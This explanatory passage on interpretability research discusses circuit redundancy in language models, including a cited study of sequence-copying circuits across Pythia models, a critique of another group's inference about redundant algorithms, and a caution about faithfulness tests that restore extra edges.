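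Patching one edge at a time would miss both edges, because whichever edge is left would still produce the behaviour, as with the loan penalty that either of two factors can trigger. For the same reason, an engineer who removed one of these circuits would not stop the behaviour. Each circuit is sufficient to produce it, but neither is a complete description of the model.

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found similar redundancy in real language models. Their main task was sequence copying, in which a model that has seen A B C D and later sees A B C should output D. They used five sets of tokens, four covering frequency bands from rare to common and one mixed set as a control. Three runs per set on each of five Pythia models produced 75 circuits.

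The circuits were less specialised than they looked, because edges found only in one band's circuits also helped with other bands. Circuits for rare tokens were larger. In every model except the smallest, a core of edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated runs on the same band gave different circuits that worked equally well.

Makou and colleagues then checked that their tests could detect real differences. They trained small models to follow two rules, copying from the prompt or recalling a memorised answer, and confirmed that in six of these models the rules relied on different components. The tests detected the difference in all six. In the copying task, the tests could still have missed accuracy advantages smaller than about 0.013 to 0.026.

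These results weaken Wu and colleagues' conclusion that models use redundant algorithms for the same task, which they infer from the lack of overlap between template circuits. To support it, they would need to test each template's circuit on prompts from the other group. They give only one example as evidence against interchangeable circuits, in which a circuit found with one prompt should have encouraged plural verbs in another but encouraged singular verbs instead.

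The test of faithfulness also has to keep only the circuit's edges. Many studies restore all of a component's outgoing edges if at least one of them is in the circuit. Makou and colleagues found that this raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Two circuits could therefore appear equally faithful because the test added the same missing edges to both.
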